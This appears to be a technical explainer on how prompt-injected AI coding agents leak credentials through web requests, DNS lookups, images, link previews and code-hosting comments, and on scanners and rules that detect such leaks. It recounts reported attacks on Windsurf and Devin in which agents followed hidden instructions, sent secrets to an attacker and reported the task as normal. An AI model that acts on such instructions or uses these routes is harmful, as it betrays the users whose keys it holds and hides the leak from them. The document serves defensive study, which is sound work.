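# How AI agents are made to leak secrets through outbound requests, and how such leaks are detected

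## What an agent can read and where it can send it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands or make requests to other machines. Many agents work on computers that hold secrets such as API keys, passwords and tokens. An agent that can read a secret and reach the internet can send that secret to an unauthorized person, which security engineers call exfiltration. This can happen without the user intending it. In the best-studied form of the attack, an outsider hides an instruction in a web page, a document or a code comment, and the agent reads it during an ordinary task and carries it out.

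Defenders disagree about where to stop such a leak. Some screen outgoing content. Others monitor incoming instructions and the agent's behaviour, restrict the destinations it may contact, or keep the secret out of its reach. Judging between these approaches requires some knowledge of how agents, operating systems and web requests work.

### The agent and its context window

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a likely continuation one token at a time. A surrounding program must open files and contact servers for it. The program gives the model a list of tools, and when the model writes a request for one in the agreed format, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the whole text again to produce the next step, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. The text available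 to the model at each step is its context window.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a test is failing. The agent lists the project's files, opens the test, runs it, searches the web for the error message and reads a forum page. Its context window now holds the vendor's instructions, one sentence from the developer, and perhaps several thousand words from files, program output and a web page written by strangers. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), text from these sources deserves different levels of trust, but it all enters the model as a single token sequence and passes through the same layers.

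Outsiders can add text to that sequence in many ways. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed eight widely used coding agents, whose typical tools read files and run terminal commands. Users can add more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. All eight agents had at least one channel through which an outsider could place text in the window. These channels included file contents, search results, fetched pages and even directory listings, since file names are text too. Agents that browse the web are even more exposed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) includes in this group full agentic browsers, chatbots with a search feature, and small custom agents that only collect product data from shops.

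### Why secrets sit in the environment

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a running program. By convention, each one is a string of the form `name=value`, according to the Linux manual's *environ(7)* page. Most are mundane, such as `HOME`, which holds the user's login directory, and `LANG`, which affects language settings.

Other environment variables hold credentials. Developers copy and share source code, and a password written into the code travels with every copy. *III. Config*, part of The Twelve-Factor App, a well-known set of rules for building web services, therefore recommends keeping everything that varies between installations in environment variables, including credentials. Its test is whether the team could publish the entire codebase at any moment without compromising a credential. Heroku, a hosting company, gives its customers the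 same advice so that credentials stay out of version control.

Developers often keep secrets on their own machines in a plain text file named `.env`, with one name-value pair per line. A tool loads these values when the program starts, so each secret is then both in the file on disk and in the memory of every program that received it.

Secrets in environment variables can reach many programs, because a new Linux process inherits a copy of its parent's environment by default. This lets a developer set a value once in a terminal and use it in every tool started from there. A coding agent started from that terminal also receives the developer's variables, and the commands it runs normally receive them too. A child process cannot change its parent's values, but its own copy is enough to leak a secret.

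Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* warns that any command its coding agent, Claude Code, runs in a cloud session can read the variables set for that session. It tells users not to put API keys there, because the service has no dedicated store for secrets. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a setting in its own coding agent, Codex, that controls which variables the launched programs receive. The setting includes a filter that matches variable names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. Because the filter checks only names, it misses `DATABASE_URL`, where developers commonly store a database's address, which may include a password.

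Claude Code's users can also write rules that deny the agent access to specific files, and Anthropic gives `.env` as an example. Such a rule blocks access to the file but doesn't protect a copy of its secrets that the agent's commands have already inherited.

### What one outbound request carries

An outbound request is any message that the agent's tools send to another machine, whether to fetch a page or to post data. A harmless one, in which an agent looks up the weather on a fictional site, has these parts:

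| Part | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup, before the request | weather.example | Finds the numeric address of the host |
| Host | weather.example | Names the site to contact |
| Path | /forecast/today | Picks out a page on that site |
| Query | city=Oslo | Adds details to the address, after a question mark |
| Headers | Preferred language, type of software, sometimes an access key | Describe the request and the sender |
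| Body | Usually empty for a fetch; a form or a file for a post | Holds the content that the sender submits |

The sender chooses what goes into nearly all of these fields, and the recipient gets them whatever it sends back. Loading a web page therefore sends information out, which reading a file on disk generally does not. For example, a site cannot return a forecast for Oslo until it receives the word "Oslo". OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a site receives the full address requested and that sites commonly log those addresses. If an attacker can get an agent to request an address with private data in it, the attacker can read the data in the log, even if the page that comes back is blank. The user may also see nothing, because software often loads embedded images and link previews in the background.

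An agent can also leak data through a name lookup, which is easy to overlook. Before a machine can contact a host, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the host's numeric address. Unless a server along the way has stored the answer, the query goes to a name server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can therefore learn which name someone looked up even if no web request follows. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the vulnerability reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published daily in the first half of August 2025. He listed anything that triggers a DNS lookup as a way for data to leave, along with browser tools and terminals.

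Headers raise a different difficulty because legitimate software routinely puts secrets in them. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes how Claude Code takes an API key from an environment variable and sends it in a header to authenticate the request. OpenAI similarly lets Codex users fill headers from variables. A credential in an outbound request therefore does not prove a leak. The request becomes exfiltration when the recipient has no right to the value, and a monitor (software or a model that examines an agent's inputs, actions or outputs) cannot determine that from the value alone.

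A network monitor may not see the value, because HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, hides a request's path, query, headers and body from everyone between sender and recipient. The host's name usually stays visible. To inspect the rest, a defender has to look at the request before it is encrypted or route it through a proxy that decrypts it.

### Instructions hidden in data

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in content that the agent reads. This differs from direct injection, where a person types the hostile instruction into the agent's ordinary interface. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in the indirect kind: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker's text can be part or all of the external content, so the attacker need not own the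 page and may only have to leave a comment under someone else's article. The paper credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating the threat in 2023 across several applications built on language models.

*AgentSys* (2026) stresses that a user's harmless request is enough to trigger the attack if it leads the agent to fetch a page containing injected text, and that an attacker can plant such text on many pages and reach many agents without contacting any of them. A tool result normally stays in the context window, so the model processes the injected text again at each later step, including steps unrelated to that page.

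Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the site runs it. Engineers can reliably prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, named it after SQL injection because both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted text.

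David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison with SQL injection misleads people about how to fix prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, he argued that a language model has no separate channel for data and only predicts the next token in a sequence. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) identifies the same root cause. Nothing enforces a boundary between the components of the context, so the model may mistake attacker-controlled data for another component, most often an instruction.

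Developers try to separate instructions from data by marking outside text with special labels and by training models to give the user's instructions priority over anything that merely looks like an instruction. These measures lower the chance that an injection works. David C regards them as an overlay on a technology that doesn't itself make this distinction, and he doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. He hedges this judgment, which is about the present design of language models. The narrower claim that no current model reliably separates instructions from data is much harder to dispute.

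Even if a model could spot every instruction in its data, it would still be hard to stop attacks, because many of those instructions are legitimate. A developer may ask an agent to install a program by following the program's own documentation, which contains instructions from an outside source. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states formally that a prompt inside external data is necessary but not sufficient for an indirect injection attack. Since blocking all such prompts breaks honest tasks and permitting them all lets attacks in, the defender has to check whether the resulting action serves a purpose that the user authorised.

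*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, which occurs only when the model follows the injected instruction instead of the user's task. Someone whose keys are at stake cares mainly about success, but a detector trained to recognise hostile wording measures presence. Its results can be a wrong guide to success in either direction, because a model may ignore an obvious injection or obey one that no detector noticed.

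### Three ingredients and a confused deputy

Injection alone does not leak a secret. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together make theft possible:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data

Each of these capabilities is ordinary, and often the reason for having the agent. In the example of the failing test, the developer's environment variables are the private data, the forum page is the untrusted content, and the tool that fetched the page can also send data out. Willison's third capability includes any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image, and even a link that the agent offers for the user to click. One tool can provide all three capabilities. Willison cites an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could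 read private repositories and public issues, which anybody can write, and could publish the private contents in a proposed code change.

He advises users to avoid the combination. Checking for it is a coarse test, since it shows that theft is possible but not how often an attempt would work. Lee and colleagues found a way to get hostile text into all eight coding agents they tested, but they extracted data from anywhere on the user's machine, with no approval or other action by the user, in only four. Approval prompts and the details of each tool evidently matter. The test also covers only theft. An injected instruction to delete files can work even if the agent has no way to send data out.

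The underlying weakness is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler's permission let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

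Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had authority both from the user who ran it and from its own licence to write in the directory, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy rejected the obvious patches. Checking for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, while banning all writes to the directory would stop people with a proper reason to write there. He favoured capabilities, objects that both identify a file and authorise their holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and could not give one he did not have.

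An agent with a developer's keys in its environment is in the same position as the compiler. It can read keys that the stranger who wrote the forum comment cannot, and if it follows the comment, it uses the developer's authority for the stranger's benefit. This is harder to fix than the compiler's problem. The compiler received the user's file name and its own built-in one by different routes, so a better interface could keep them apart. In a context window, the developer's request and the stranger's comment arrive by the same route. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and tells designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. For a coding agent with an inherited environment and an open network connection, that means reading every variable it received and sending the values to any host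 on the internet.

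## How an injected instruction becomes a leaked secret

A leak of this kind has six stages. Hidden instructions reach the agent inside some content, the agent mistakes them for part of its task, and it reads a secret. It then puts the secret into an outgoing message, the recipient logs the message, and the user gets an ordinary answer. Most stages leave a trace, but the traces are in different places, and few people can see more than one or two. The example below, including its key and sites, is fictional.

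### One leak, stage by stage

Nadia maintains a ferry company's booking site. In her terminal, the variable `FERRY_API_KEY` holds `FAKE-FERRY-0417`, a key that lets programs change bookings. She starts a coding agent from that terminal and asks it why the site shows every departure an hour late.

The agent searches the web and opens a forum thread where a stranger has posted a reply containing instructions for agents. Nadia never visits the thread. The instructions could also have come from a file in her own project. *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025), an advisory by the security company HiddenLayer on the code editor Windsurf, describes a test in which the researcher put instructions in a README, the file that introduces a project.

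The evidence left at this stage is the injected text. It stays on the forum until the stranger edits or deletes it, and it is also in the agent's transcript, the record of what the agent read and did, if the product keeps full tool results. A person who looks at either copy may not notice the instructions. HiddenLayer's were in a comment, which is hidden when the file is viewed with formatting, and Willison describes a report by Rehberger on Google's coding agent Jules in which the instructions were written in invisible characters.

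The stranger's reply presents its instructions as a way to diagnose wrong departure times, and the model treats them as part of the job. It produces a tool request in the same format as the ones it makes for Nadia, so the surrounding program handles it the same way. The only evidence is a step in the transcript that Nadia's question did not call for, and someone would have to compare that step with her question to notice it.

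The agent then lists its environment variables, and the key appears in the output. The transcript normally shows the command and its result. The operating system usually keeps no record, because a program that reads its own inherited variables opens no file. If the key were in a `.env` file, software that audits file access could log the read, but coding agents also open such files for legitimate reasons. When the model runs on a vendor's servers, the key also goes there with the rest of the context window, and the vendor may store it. A single command can also read the key and send it without printing it, so the value never enters the context window and a monitor that examines only the model's text will miss it.

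Next, the agent requests a page from `collector.example` and includes the key in the query part of the address. Nadia could find the full address in the transcript. Her company's network staff could also find it if their proxy decrypts web traffic. Otherwise, they would see only the host's name and the time. Redaction can hide the key even from people who have the right log. *Create Secret*, a manual page from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes a setting that marks a stored secret as sensitive so that logs redact it. This protects the secret from people who read the logs, but may also leave an investigator unsure what a request carried.

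The server at `collector.example` writes the address to its request log and returns a blank page. HiddenLayer received its own test secret this way. The ferry company can't inspect the stranger's log. The next trace it can see may be at the booking service that issued the key, where requests start to arrive from an unfamiliar machine once the stranger is already using the key.

Meanwhile the agent finds the real fault, a wrong time zone, corrects it, and truthfully tells Nadia so. HiddenLayer's injected instructions also had the agent finish with a message that setup was complete. Nadia could still discover the extra request by reading the transcript, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* tells Codex users to review the work log every time. This means reading a long record of a task that seems to have gone well.

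| Stage | Trace | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions enter | The text on the forum and in the transcript | Scan outside content before the model processes it |
| The agent adopts them | A step that the departure times do not explain | Compare each proposed action with the user's request |
| The agent reads the key | A command that lists variables, usually with its output | Keep the key out of the agent's environment |
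| The key goes into a request | The full address in the transcript or a decrypting proxy; the host's name in other network logs | Search outgoing data for known keys; block unapproved hosts |
| The recipient logs it | An entry in the stranger's log; later, unfamiliar use of the key at the booking service | Watch for unusual use and replace the key |
| Nadia gets a normal answer | A step in the transcript that the answer leaves out | Review the transcript, by hand or with a monitor |

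### The ways out

Nadia's agent sent the key by fetching a page, but it could have used other routes. The most important difference between these routes is which program makes the request, because that determines whether the user has to approve it and whose logs record it.

In a **direct request**, the agent runs a terminal command or writes a short script that contacts the outsider's machine. This route can carry the most data, since a request body can hold whole files. It is also fairly visible, because the command is in the transcript and many products ask the user before running one.

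An injected instruction can leak a secret by making an agent fetch a web page whose address contains it. Developers often treat fetching a page as harmless reading and let the agent do it without asking permission. Willison (2025) discusses a fetching tool from Anthropic that prevents this kind of leak by not opening addresses the model has composed itself. Where the request is recorded depends on where the tool runs. According to Cognition's *Web and Docs Search in Windsurf Plugins*, the Windsurf agent reads pages from the user's own device, so the request passes through the user's network and can appear in an employer's logs. If a tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor has that record instead.

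**An image that loads automatically** can leak a secret without the agent using a tool. The agent writes the image's address into its answer, and the chat window contacts that address to display the picture. Requiring approval for tools doesn't prevent this, because no tool runs. In *Windsurf*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger notes that the image can be a single transparent pixel, which the user will not see.

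Willison (2026) describes a similar case in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent's messages could contain external images, so opening a message could send data out. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), an entry in a Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, describes a similar problem in the code editor Cursor. When anyone, including its agent, wrote a certain kind of data file, the editor could fetch an address named in that file without asking. Cursor's developers fixed this in version 0.51.0.

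Many messaging apps show a **link preview**, a small card with a title and picture, under a link. To build the card, the app requests the linked page as soon as the message arrives. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains how this can leak data when people talk to an agent through such an app. An injected instruction gets the agent to include a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address, and the app sends that data to the attacker when it requests the page. Without previews, the user would have to click the link for the data to leak.

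PromptArmor, a security company, found that OpenClaw, an agent that people often run through chat apps, could leak data through link previews in its default Telegram configuration. After its testers turned previews off in OpenClaw's settings, the data stopped arriving at their test site. The site also counts the programs that visit it to build previews, including Slack's and Telegram's. The messaging services run these programs, so a monitor on the agent's own network connection would record a chat message to Telegram but no request to the attacker's site.

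Claude Code asks the user to approve most terminal commands but runs a small group without asking. According to Willison, Rehberger found that this group included diagnostic tools that look up hosts. An injected instruction could therefore use them to send data out through a name lookup without the user's approval. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists this flaw as CVE-2025-55284, along with a similar leak of secrets from Amazon Q Developer. A web proxy does not record such a leak, but the organisation's own DNS server may if it keeps logs.

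An agent that works on a code-hosting site normally has permission to post there, and a public comment can carry a secret out just as a web request can. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes a test in which an Anthropic tool that reviews code on GitHub published credentials in a comment. The agent contacts the site all day with a valid login, so the hostname doesn't look suspicious. The attacker doesn't need a server and only has to read the page. This is the only route that leaves the stolen data where the victim can see it too.

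### Rehberger's tests of Windsurf and Devin

Rehberger tested several of these routes on commercial products in 2025. One was Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent called Cascade that ran on the developer's computer. *Hijacking Windsurf*, published on Embrace The Red, describes how he placed instructions at the top of a source file and asked Cascade to analyse the file. Cascade read the project's `.env` file and used its page-reading tool to send the contents to his server. Windsurf did not ask for approval. He also got data out through an image in the chat window, again without any action by the user.

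Another test involved Cascade's memory, a store of notes that the agent carries from one conversation to the next. Embrace The Red reports that Cascade saved new memories without asking, so an injected instruction could be saved as a memory. Combined with the image route, this let the attacker keep collecting data from later conversations, even after the developer had closed the original file. Unlike a one-time leak, this attack leaves a trace, because the instruction stays in the list of memories. Rehberger advises users to check that list regularly, but he admits that he sometimes didn't notice the agent adding an entry during ordinary use.

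He reported the findings to Windsurf on 30 May 2025. The company acknowledged them within days and then stopped answering. He published the findings after about three months but withheld the injected text because the flaws were still unfixed. Windsurf then told him it would work on fixes but gave no date.

HiddenLayer independently confirmed the main finding in Windsurf 1.12.12 and older versions. Its leak worked even after the researcher switched off automatic execution. HiddenLayer wrote to the vendor on 1 August 2025, followed up, and had received no reply when it published on 17 October.

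Devin works on a machine in the cloud, often with nobody watching, and in 2025 that machine had unrestricted internet access by default. Users could store secrets in Devin's settings, and Devin made them available as environment variables while it worked. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* describes how Rehberger, who paid $500 for a month's access, targeted those variables.

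In one test, Rehberger asked Devin to investigate an open issue on GitHub, which contained his instructions in the form of a bug report. Devin tried to send the variables from the terminal, ran into several errors, corrected its request and succeeded. A fixed script would have stopped at the first error, so the skills that make an agent useful for debugging also helped this attack. In another test, Devin wrote a small script to prepare the data and then opened his site in its browser. It also pasted access tokens for Jira and Slack, two workplace tools, into a form on an outside website, and it leaked variables through an image in its chat window. Rehberger did not have to approve any of these steps. Devin refused some attempts, but he got past the refusals by changing how he asked.

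When Devin posted a Slack message with a link containing hidden data, nothing leaked until Rehberger clicked the link himself. He concluded that Cognition had turned off link previews for Devin's messages. The data was not visible to him in the text.

Cognition received his report on 6 April 2025 and acknowledged it a few days later. It did not answer his questions about fixes, and he published after more than 120 days. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* lists his recommendations to the company, which were to block outbound connections by default, have users approve sensitive operations outside the chat, and warn customers that an injection can compromise any secret on Devin's machine.

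A specialist ran these demonstrations using injected text he wrote himself, and he could try again when it failed. The demonstrations show that the leaks were possible in the versions he tested, and HiddenLayer's result strengthens the evidence for the Windsurf leak. They do not give a success rate, which requires repeated trials like those discussed in later sections.

### What has changed since

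Cognition now publishes both products. It renamed Windsurf "Devin Desktop" on 2 June 2026 and removed Cascade from it on 8 September, according to its release notes (Cognition, 2026), so the agent that Rehberger attacked is no longer part of the editor. The notes list no fix for his findings. The closest entry, from December 2025, is an option to lower the permissions of Cascade's page-fetching tool, with no explanation of what that changes in practice. A test procedure in rhyannonjoy's *Key Findings for Cascade’s Web Search Behavior, Explicit @web* includes approving Cascade's requests to read pages, so at least one version did ask first.

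The agent that replaced Cascade has clearer rules. By default, according to a table from Cognition, it reads files without asking but needs approval to make a web request or run a terminal command. An injected instruction could therefore still get it to open a `.env` file, but the user would have a chance to block the request that would send out the contents.

Users can weaken this protection in several ways. The approval prompt for a web page includes an option to allow all future fetches, according to Cognition's current manual, and a "Bypass" mode removes prompts altogether. In "Smart" mode, a second model approves actions it classifies as clearly safe, though reading a `.env` file always requires the user's consent. An "Autonomous" mode runs commands and fetches without prompts and relies on the operating system to confine them, but Cognition describes this mode's network filter as "currently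 unstable". All these rules apply to tools, so they do not by themselves stop a chat window from loading an image.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) describes another flaw in the Windsurf editor, published in April 2026. Hostile web content could make Windsurf change its own configuration, connect to a malicious tool server and run commands. An attacker could then read any secret that Windsurf could reach.

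Cognition says that the cloud version of Devin now gives each secret to the particular commands and tools that need it. Administrators can also limit a session to an allowlist of permitted destinations. Cognition's *Security profiles* says that this limit covers terminal commands, browsing and scripts. An allowlist would have blocked the terminal and browser leaks in Rehberger's tests if his server was not on it. However, the allowlist is optional, and a session without a profile still runs unrestricted, although Rehberger had asked for restrictions by default.

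After reviewing the August 2025 reports, Willison thought the flaws vendors had left open were mostly ones whose fixes would make the tools much less useful. Cutting off internet access would have that effect, since coding agents need it to install packages and read documentation. Even so, OpenAI by default gives a Codex cloud task full internet access only while its setup scripts run, then cuts the connection before the agent takes over. Users can choose to leave it on.

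## The case for screening what leaves: patterns, entropy and known secrets

If an agent needs its internet connection, a defender can search each outgoing message for secrets and block any message that contains one. A program between Nadia's agent and the internet could have found `FAKE-FERRY-0417` in the address that the agent requested from `collector.example` and blocked the request. Security teams call this data loss prevention (DLP). Related tools called secret scanners search source code for keys that developers left there. Most of these tools use pattern-based screening, which compares text with fixed rules for what a secret or a leak looks like.

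### Why builders favour fixed rules

Fixed rules are fast and need little computing power. In *Rare Not Random*, the creator of Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, timed one common test of whether a string looks random at about 5 microseconds per string. Pattern matching takes longer, but scanning a whole project is still quick. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reports that its scanner checked 22,009 lines of code in 0.87 seconds. The Gitleaks creator objects to using a language model as the main detector, calling this lazy, expensive and slow, but does not object to a model reviewing what the rules have found.

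Engineers can also inspect fixed rules. An alarm can include the rule's name and the text it matched, and an engineer can often trace a mistake to a few characters. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested 24 rules from a open-source scanner that Mishra had developed, generating keys that fit each rule and placing them in different surroundings, such as a settings file or a web address. In ten kinds of surroundings, the right rule fired at least 99.7% of the time. For keys that ended in a hyphen, it fired only 52% of the time, because five rules marked the end of a key in a way that fails after a hyphen. As a result, the scanner missed one in 64 keys from the email service SendGrid. Mishra's first repair broke two of the rules in another situation. Rerunning the tests exposed this, and a second repair fixed all five.

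Screening outgoing text requires no access to the model. It works the same way with any company's model, and its rules do not become obsolete when a new model version is released.

The builders' best argument is that a screen catches accidents as well as attacks. The security company GitGuardian counted more than 10 million secrets exposed on public GitHub in 2022, according to *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023). *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites 12.8 million for 2023. Developers typically publish them by mistake. An agent can do the same, for example by pasting a command's output into a bug report without removing the key. A screen of the report would find the key even though there were no hostile instructions for a monitor to detect. *IssueGuard* (2026) describes a tool that checks GitHub issue reports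 for secrets before the developer submits them.

### Rules about the text

Many companies issue keys in a **known format**. Amazon's cloud access keys commonly start with the letters AKIA and have a fixed length. A rule can describe such a format with a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) presents a scanner for live web traffic that has 134 of these rules. Such rules raise few false alarms because ordinary text rarely fits the format, although Basak and colleagues found that a rule for keys from the payment company Stripe also matched a dummy key filled with ones. Their main limitation is that someone has to write one for each provider. In the same study, the scanner TruffleHog had no rule for two of the services whose keys appeared in the test. Scanners are also unlikely to have a rule for the booking service that issued Nadia's key.

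A **suspicious name next to a value** can reveal a secret with no known format. For example, the words "API key" in `FERRY_API_KEY=FAKE-FERRY-0417` would trigger such a rule. SecretSifter has another 52 rules that match a value only when the vendor's name is nearby. These rules work only if the name is sent with the value, and they can also flag harmless text. Basak and colleagues describe a rule that searched for GitLab tokens near the word "gitlab". It flagged "add-a-file-using-the-", part of the address of a GitLab help page, because the phrase had the right length and used permitted characters.

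**Decoding** helps when software has rewritten a value before sending it. In web addresses, percent codes replace certain characters, and the common Base64 scheme writes any data using 64 printable characters. Anyone can reverse these encodings without a password, so a screen can undo them before applying its other rules, though it can only undo changes that its builders anticipated. Open Source For You's *Open Source Successor To Gitleaks Arrives With Launch Of Betterleaks* reports that Betterleaks, a newer scanner by the creator of Gitleaks, automatically detects secrets encoded two or three times.

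An **exact match** doesn't require guessing what a secret looks like, because the operator already knows its own secrets. Nadia's company could give the screen a list that includes `FAKE-FERRY-0417`, and the screen would search every outgoing message for that value. A long random key almost never appears in other text by coincidence, so a match is strong evidence that the key is leaving, but a short password that is an ordinary word would cause constant false alarms. The operator can also add honeytokens, which are fake secrets planted to reveal a leak.

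Exact matching requires someone to keep the list of secrets current, since a key created this morning may not be on it. The screen also becomes a valuable target if it stores a copy of every secret. An operator can reduce that risk by storing only a fingerprint of each secret, a value computed from the secret that nobody can practically reverse if the secret is long and random. The screen then computes fingerprints for pieces of the outgoing text and compares them with the list.

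Legitimate requests also carry credentials, so the operator needs to record which hosts may receive each key. Waldrep (2026) recommends this in *4 Ways Your AI Coding Agent Exfiltrates Secrets* but warns that it takes a lot of configuration.

### How entropy works

Scanners use entropy to find random-looking strings when they have no known format or suspicious name to go on. It measures, in bits per character, how evenly a string's characters are spread:

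H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string taken up by one particular character, and the sum covers every different character in the string.

The word "development" has 11 letters. The letter e appears three times, so its p is 3/11, and it adds (3/11) × log₂(11/3), or about 0.51 bits. The other eight letters appear once each and add (1/11) × log₂ 11 apiece, or about 2.52 bits in all. The total is about 3.03 bits. In a string of 20 different characters, each p is 1/20 and the total is log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits.

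A scanner flags strings whose entropy exceeds a chosen cutoff. Gitleaks uses 3.5 bits for secrets without a specific format, and SecretSifter has the same default. That cutoff separates "development" from the 20-character string, but it also excludes every string shorter than 12 characters. A string of n characters scores at most log₂ n, when no character repeats, so an 11-character string can't score above 3.46. Many passwords are therefore too short to be flagged. Nadia's key has 15 characters, but four of them appear twice, so it scores 3.37 and is also missed.

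Entropy also flags harmless text, because the formula counts characters and ignores their order. Any rearrangement of the letters in "development" scores 3.03 bits. Basak and colleagues compare the phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString" with a jumble of 47 letters and digits that looks like a key. By the formula, the phrase scores 4.09 bits and the jumble 4.12, so no cutoff could usefully separate them. (The paper prints 4.11 and 4.08, which reverses their order.) Scanners also flagged many commit IDs, the long identifiers that the version-control program Git gives to saved changes. These look random but don't grant access to anything.

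*Rare Not Random* proposes replacing entropy with a test based on how language models split text into tokens. Common words become a few long tokens, while random strings break into many short ones. The test divides a string's length by its number of tokens and flags the string as a possible secret if the result is below 2.5. "lookingatcomputer" has 17 characters and three tokens, which gives 5.7. A made-up key of 24 characters breaks into 22 tokens, which gives 1.1. The test catches the short password "mcjrx4", whose entropy is only 2.58 bits, but misses passwords built from ordinary words, such as "password123".

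### Rules about what the agent does

A screen can also check actions, for example by raising an alarm when an agent lists environment variables or opens a credential file such as `.env`. This alerts the operator before the secret leaves the machine. But it also interrupts honest work, such as when a developer asks an agent to find out why a program cannot read its settings. Most operators would therefore want these actions to trigger a question to the user or closer monitoring rather than a block.

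Another rule raises an alarm when **a request to a new host follows a sensitive read**. Nadia's agent listed its variables and then contacted `collector.example` for the first time in the session. Either step could be innocent alone, but together they fit the pattern of a leak. This rule can work even if the screen cannot recognise the key in the request. It requires a record of the whole session and a definition of "new", which could mean new to the session, the project or the company. Coding agents often open unfamiliar documentation sites, so a strict version would raise many alarms after a single read of `.env`.

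*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that rules about behaviour are needed for hijacked agents. Traditional DLP works when a leak has recognisable content or breaks a clear policy at one point in the network. A hijacked agent may instead send data through an encrypted service that it uses legitimately, so the defender has to decide whether the agent should have performed the read or the request at all. The two rules above partly address this, but they don't take into account what the user asked for. They would treat Nadia's agent the same way if she had told it to test the key against a new server.

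### Where the rules can run

A defender can apply these rules in several places, and each place gives a different view of the same leak.

The program that runs the agent's tools can check each **tool call** before carrying it out, while the text is still unencrypted. This is also a good place to check calls to MCP tools because, as Waldrep points out, the tool server can forward whatever it receives, and the original call may never pass through a web proxy. A terminal command can be harder to judge because it may contain only the name of a variable, and the **shell** (the program that runs the command) fills in the value later.

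Monitoring software can also watch system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system for access to files or the network. Watching them shows when a program opens `.env` but reveals little about web traffic. According to *AgentBouncer* (2026), installing a package and sending a secret to an attacker both appear at this level as a connection to a numeric address. AgentBouncer therefore lets programs connect only to their own machine and to a proxy, which examines the full address and body of each request.

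A **proxy** is the natural place to check the finished request, if it can decrypt the traffic. Waldrep stresses that the proxy should scan the host's name before looking it up, because the lookup can leak a secret. Most proxies don't do this. The proxy also has to extract text from forms and uploaded files before it can search them, and Waldrep recommends blocking any request body it can't read.

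In a **repository**, where a team stores its code, a scanner can check each change before Git saves it, or check the whole project before the team releases it. This removes secrets that an agent could otherwise find in the code, and it can catch a key that the agent tries to publish there, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending a key to a website. Scanning **logs** comes too late to prevent a leak, but the ferry company can use it to find out which key to replace.

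| Kind of rule | Would it catch Nadia's leak? | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Known key format | Only if someone has written a rule for the booking service | Tool call, proxy, repository, logs |
| Suspicious name next to a value | Only if the request includes the variable's name | Tool call, proxy, repository, logs |
| Entropy above 3.5 bits | No, the key scores 3.37 | Tool call, proxy, repository, logs |
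| Exact match with a listed secret | Yes | Tool call, proxy, repository, logs |
| Decoding before matching | Makes no difference, as the agent sent the key unencoded | Anywhere that content is readable |
| Read of variables or a credential file | Yes, before the key leaves | Tool call, shell, logs |
| Sensitive read, then a new host | Yes | Tool call, or shell and proxy together; logs |

### How one scanner combines its rules

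Real scanners apply several rules in sequence, usually starting with a broad search and then discarding false alarms. AGENT AUDIT, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues, checks an agent's Python code and configuration files before anyone runs the agent. It searches for secrets in three stages:

1. More than 40 regular expressions pick out candidates, including API keys with known prefixes, login tokens and the addresses that programs use to connect to databases.
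2. An entropy test rejects placeholders with low scores. The scanner also discards candidates that match a harmless construction in a common Python library.
3. The scanner lowers its confidence in a candidate that appears in a test or an example file, where developers often put fake keys.

A shared rule engine then removes duplicates and sorts all findings by a confidence score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.92 or more marks a serious problem that needs immediate action, and the scanner can make an automated release fail. A score of at least 0.60 produces a warning, and one of at least 0.30 produces a note. The scanner hides anything lower. The developers chose these limits by trial, not from a formal model. Because the limits filter out fake keys in example files, they also make a real key there easier to overlook.

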